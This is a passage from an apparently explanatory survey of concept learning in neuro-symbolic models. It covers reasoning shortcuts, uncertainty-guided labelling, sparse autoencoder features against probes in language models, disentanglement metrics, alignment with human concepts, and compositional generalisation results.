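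| BDD-OIA: concept calibration error | 38.9 | 16.0 | 18.9 |

The large improvement on the digit tasks depends on the variant. The variant that achieved it encourages doubt only among combinations that lead to the correct label, which requires the rules to be in a form that a program can process efficiently. The simpler variant read 0.4% of the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd correctly, no better than DeepProbLog. On the real driving images of BDD-OIA, bears was slightly ahead in both concept quality and calibration. These BDD-OIA figures differ considerably from those in the bears paper, even for DeepProbLog alone, so they are comparable only within each study.

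The higher concept accuracy on MNIST-Half must come from the method's inductive bias, not from the labels, so it may not carry over to another task. A model can also be well calibrated and still learn poor concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, NeSyDM had a calibration error of only 2.6% while misreading four digits out of five. Its calibrated confidence there shows that the predicted concepts should not be trusted.

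### Spending labels where the models disagree

Measured doubt can also help choose which images to label when concept labels are limited. In the three-model example, labelling a single 2, 3 or 4 rules out both shortcuts and determines all the digits, while labelling a 0 rules out neither. The entropy column identifies exactly the images worth labelling.

In the bears paper, Marconato and colleagues tested this strategy on the puzzle with coloured shapes. They gave DeepProbLog labels for ten red squares, then requested labels for the objects whose concepts it predicted with the least certainty. With bears, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. Without bears, it levelled off at around 75%, the same as with randomly chosen objects. DeepProbLog assigns high confidence to good and bad concepts alike, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to which labels are missing.

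This result comes from one synthetic data set, and the strategy has the same weakness as the agreement test. If every member of the ensemble makes the same mistake, the ensemble shows no uncertainty about it, so the strategy never selects the label that would correct it. Reserving some labels for randomly chosen images is therefore sensible.

### Recovering known concepts from language models

Large language models have no built-in list of concepts, so researchers look for concepts in the model's internal activity after training. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when the concepts in each sentence are already known. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar. Each sentence had labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (three values) and domain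 (four values, such as news or science). The researchers could also control how often two values, such as "science" and "positive", occurred together.

Researchers ran sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared sparse autoencoders, which find features without labels, with probes, simple classifiers trained on concept labels. The probes matched the true concepts substantially better until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Labels are therefore the better choice for someone who already knows which concepts to look for.

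By the usual disentanglement metrics, the autoencoders did well in that most features responded to only one concept, but badly in that each concept was spread over many features. A classifier generally needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as it could.

Those scores suggest that changing a feature should affect only its own concept. To test this, the researchers took the feature most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its highest normal activity, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure what changed. They define selectivity as the change in the intended value divided by the total change in all values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three types of autoencoder, both language models and two levels of correlation. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but they are spread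 over seven to nine other values, so each averages about half the intended effect. The researchers had expected the opposite failure, that a feature would barely change its own concept.

A further experiment ruled out interference between features as an explanation, because changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. However, if the "science" feature raises the score for science by 2 and the score for positive sentiment by 1, and the "positive" feature raises positive sentiment by 3, then changing both raises positive sentiment by 4. The effects add perfectly, but the "science" feature still changes the sentiment. A feature may respond to one concept, and its effects may add to those of another feature, but neither result is evidence that changing it will change only that concept. Testing that requires changing the feature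 and measuring the other concepts.

These effects may differ in size in other settings. The sentences were artificial, the study covered only four concepts, and raising activity to five times its normal maximum is an extreme change that may cause some of the side effects. Earlier research cited by Mueller and colleagues also found that the feature that best detects a concept in the input may differ from the one that controls it in the output.

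## Whether disentangled concepts are necessary or sufficient for trustworthy reasoning

Disentangled concepts are not sufficient for trustworthy reasoning, because a model can keep its concepts separate and still attach the wrong names to them. They are necessary for predicting every concept correctly, but not for predicting labels accurately.

### Swapped and merged concepts

The car always acts correctly with either the extractor that swaps red lights and pedestrians or the one that reports both as red lights. The table is an original calculation that leaves out the green light and assumes that red lights and pedestrians are independent, each present in half of the scenes.

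| | Swapped | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | 1 | 0.31 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| Correct red-light outputs | 50% | 75% |
| Correct pedestrian outputs | 50% | 50% |
| Kinds of "stop" scene with a true explanation | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Scenes with a pedestrian in which the ambulance goes | half | all |

The swapped extractor gets a perfect disentanglement score on both metrics because they ignore the order of the coordinates. But its explanations are worse than the merged extractor's. It gives a pedestrian as the reason when only a red light is present, and vice versa, so it is right only when both are present. The merged extractor always gives a red light as the reason, which is present in two of the three kinds of scene.

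Renaming can fix the swapped extractor but not the merged one. An engineer has to notice the swap first, though, and can't detect it from a disentanglement score.

### Matching a person's vocabulary

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) argues that a concept is interpretable only to people who can match it with a concept they already have. A doctor may need an explanation that uses the word "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to a patient. Even the true factors behind an image can be unsuitable. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people judge ripeness by redness, so a network that recovered those processes perfectly would explain little to a shopper.

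Marconato and colleagues call the required match "alignment" and illustrate it with a set of knobs, one for each of a person's concepts. The person turns one knob, say the distance to a pedestrian, and watches which of the model's outputs changes. Alignment requires each output to respond to only one of the person's concepts, and to rise or fall steadily as that concept changes. They prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, so alignment is stricter because it also requires the second.

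Two earlier shortcuts show the difference. In both, each output depends on a single digit but does not change steadily with it. In the parity task, the output is the same for 2 and 4. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the shift by five gives each digit a different output, but the output climbs from 5 to 9 as the digit goes from 0 to 4, then drops to 0.

The definition of alignment allows the outputs to be in any order, so even the swapped extractor counts as aligned. Alignment alone is therefore not enough for a model whose rules already name its concepts.

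Concepts are much easier to name when the representation is aligned. According to Marconato and colleagues, translating $\ell$ yes-or-no concepts from an arbitrary lossless code can take up to $2^\ell$ labelled examples, whereas an aligned representation needs only one controlled change per concept. For the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA, that means up to about 2.1 million examples compared with 21 changes.

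Aligned concepts provably cannot leak information about other properties. If the outputs for "fur" and "tail" are aligned, for example, a classifier can't use hidden details in them to tell cats from dogs. The proof applies only to images on which the alignment holds. This is why GlanceNets leaked information on unfamiliar digits until a rejection step filtered those digits out.

Some uses do not require perfect alignment. A model that explains whether apples are ripe has to represent red correctly, but not blue. Alignment also does not guarantee understanding, since a person can still misread an explanation because they are inattentive or because it contains too much information.

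### Concepts that affect one another

Testing a representation by changing one concept at a time is harder when one concept influences another. For example, heating a piece of metal also changes its colour, so a correct representation must change in both its temperature and colour coordinates. It would therefore fail a test that allows only one coordinate to change.

Marconato and colleagues handle this case by requiring each group of model outputs to correspond to one group of human concepts, through a translation that a person can follow and reverse. Outputs within a group may mix the concepts in it. For example, a model may store an object's position as a distance and an angle, although a person thinks of it as left–right and up–down. Changes to the concepts then carry over correctly to the outputs. Heating the metal changes the outputs for temperature and colour, while painting it changes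 only the output for colour.

A further condition applies if the model has its own account of how its concepts affect one another, for instance to answer "what if" questions. Its predictions must agree with the person's after translation:

$$\beta\big[\,p(H \mid do(H_i = h))\,\big] = p(M \mid do(M_j = m)).$$

Here $H$ stands for the person's concepts and $M$ for the model's. The function $\beta$ translates $H$ into $M$, $m$ is the translation of $h$, and $do$ means that someone sets a value rather than observing it. The left side is the effect computed in the person's concepts and then translated into the model's. The right side is the effect computed in the model after the action has been translated.

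Suppose the light influences whether people cross, so that pedestrians appear in 80% of scenes with a red light and 20% of scenes without one, and the two kinds of scene are equally common. An extractor could report both concepts perfectly. But if the model has no causal link from lights to pedestrians, it will predict a 50% chance of a pedestrian whether or not someone sets the light to red. Plain disentanglement does not rule this out, because it constrains how each output depends on the image's factors but not the links between outputs.

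Alignment is also harder to measure when concepts depend on one another. When they are independent, an engineer can use a version of DCI that predicts the concepts with a linear formula. A perfect score implies alignment, but an aligned output that varies nonlinearly with its concept may score lower. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues found no existing metric suited to dependent concepts.

### Accuracy and learning speed

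The merged extractor shows that accurate, rule-abiding labels on familiar data do not require disentangled concepts. In the 2019 study of 12,600 autoencoders, higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably go with learning from fewer examples, a benefit often claimed for disentanglement on new tasks. The study trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation, then divided their accuracy after 100 labelled examples by their accuracy after 10,000. A ratio near 1 means that 100 examples worked almost as well as 10,000.

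The study noted that its models rarely disentangled the factors well, so better models might show a benefit. But the task also seems to have mattered. van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, used the same six methods but found a benefit on a harder task. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and a network had to choose the right image from six. One to three factors, such as the object's colour or size, stayed constant within each row.

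In 2019, van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 3,600 networks to solve visual reasoning puzzles using representations from 360 autoencoders. Networks generally learned from fewer puzzles when their representations were more disentangled. Locatello and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with autoencoders trained on pairs of images and also found better sample efficiency, but only when puzzles were scarce. Disentanglement can therefore reduce the number of labelled examples needed for some tasks, but with enough examples an entangled representation may do just as well.

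### New combinations of familiar concepts

Researchers also hope that a model with separate concepts will handle combinations of factors that never appeared in training. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained autoencoders on images with some combinations missing, then had them redraw images showing those combinations. For simple shapes, they divided the range of each of five factors into three parts, giving 243 combinations. Every model succeeded when only one combination was missing.

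When the researchers removed all squares from the right half of the training images, every model failed to draw them there, although they still contained squares on the left and other shapes on the right. Even a decoder that received the true factor values failed. The degree of disentanglement affected only the kind of mistake. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew a different shape that had appeared there in training.

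Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, traced this failure to the later layers, which mixed the disentangled inputs back together. Their networks received separate horizontal and vertical coordinates and were trained to draw a blurred spot at that position. No training image had a spot in the centre. When given coordinates there, the networks drew several spots, in effect adding together training images that shared one coordinate with the input.

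Training on stripes solved the problem because each stripe showed a single coordinate, which let the network learn to draw each coordinate separately. With spots alone, the number of training images needed grew with the cube of the image's width, but with stripes and a few spots it grew in proportion to the width.

A neuro-symbolic predictor maps images to concepts, and disentangled autoencoders have not solved the problem of recognising concepts in new combinations. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), classifiers trained on the autoencoders' representations often did no better than chance on unseen pairs of shape and size. According to the paper, if the training data contain no yellow circles, a classifier can learn that yellow rules out a circle, even when colour and shape have separate coordinates.

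Separating the networks themselves has worked better. For *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 image models with labels for every attribute, then tested them on combinations of attributes missing from training. The table compares three designs. An answer counts as correct only if every attribute is right.

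| Design | Extra parameters | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network for all attributes | none | 41.6% | 11.3% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Separate first layer for each attribute | 6–16% | 54.0% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 54.3% |
| Separate network for each attribute | 300–600% | 70.8% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 54.0% |

A separate first layer gave much of the benefit with little downside. Even so, the best designs got a quarter to a half of the images of unfamiliar combinations wrong, while almost every model in the study was perfect on familiar ones. Separate networks do not guarantee a disentangled representation, so these results support building networks this way more than they support choosing models by their disentanglement scores.

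*FlowComposer* (2026) found a similar benefit in models that recognise new pairs of attributes and objects. Performance fell on every data set without the component that separates attributes from objects, although on some data sets this component also discarded useful information. However, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations as unclear.

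### Correct symbols, poor reasoning

Correct concepts are not enough for trustworthy reasoning if the model has to learn how to reason with them. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, tested this by comparing two versions of Logic Tensor Networks on images of number puzzles such as Sudoku. Both versions recognised about 95% of the digits used in training.

The baseline, called "grounding-only", goes from the image to a finished solution in one step. The iterative version starts with probabilities for the digit in each cell and repeatedly adjusts them to fit the rules better. During training, it compares its probabilities with the correct solution after every step. Each test used a kind of puzzle absent from the training data.

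| Test | Baseline | Iterative version |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5–9, after training on 0–4 | 8% (4 of 50) | 62% (31 of 50) |
| Arithmetic rules, after training on Sudoku | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles, after training on easier ones | 4% | 36% |

The paper reports overall accuracies of 11.3% and 51.2%, although the three results for the iterative version average 50.0%.

The baseline's low scores on arithmetic and hard puzzles support the main claim that recognising digits is not enough to solve new kinds of puzzle. But the two versions differ in design as well as training, so some of the gap between their scores may come from the extra computation steps. The name "grounding-only" is also misleading, because the baseline was trained on finished solutions rather than on labels for the digits. A conventional Sudoku program would solve the puzzles once it had the right digits, so the result applies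 only to models that learn their reasoning procedure.

A third version received the correct symbols instead of images and trained only the reasoning steps. It scored 0.45 for satisfying the puzzle's constraints, compared with 0.76 for the full iterative version, and solved an average of eight fewer puzzles out of 50. Shahid and Rothe suggest that training on uncertain input makes the reasoning more robust. The comparison is weak evidence for their other conclusion, that grounding is necessary, because the version given correct symbols did worse.

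The test with new digits concerns the ability to tell digits apart without identifying them, which Harnad calls discrimination. Neither version could identify the digits 5 to 9, so the baseline's failure there is weak evidence of what good grounding can achieve. The iterative version could still discriminate between them, and Shahid and Rothe credit this for its 31 solved puzzles. Discrimination is enough for Sudoku, whose rules still hold if the 7s and 8s are swapped, but arithmetic puzzles require the digits' actual values.

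### What each use requires

An extractor that predicts every concept correctly is disentangled, because each output then depends only on the corresponding concept. However, few uses require every concept to be correct, and some do not require any of them to be.

| Use | Must the concepts be separate? | Must the names be correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate labels on familiar data | No | No |
| Labels that follow from the rules and reported concepts | No | No |
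| Learning a related task from few examples | Not required, but can help | No |
| Naming the outputs one at a time after training | Yes | Not beforehand |
| Explaining a decision | Those the explanation cites | Those the explanation cites |
| Using the extractor under new rules | Those that affect the new label | Those that affect the new label |
| Proving a safety property of the real scene | Those in the property and the rule | Those in the property and the rule |
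| Answering "what if" questions | Those in the question and answer | Yes, and the causal links must be correct |

The ambulance's rule depends only on pedestrians, so 200 test images with pedestrian labels are more useful to its builder than a high disentanglement score averaged over all concepts.
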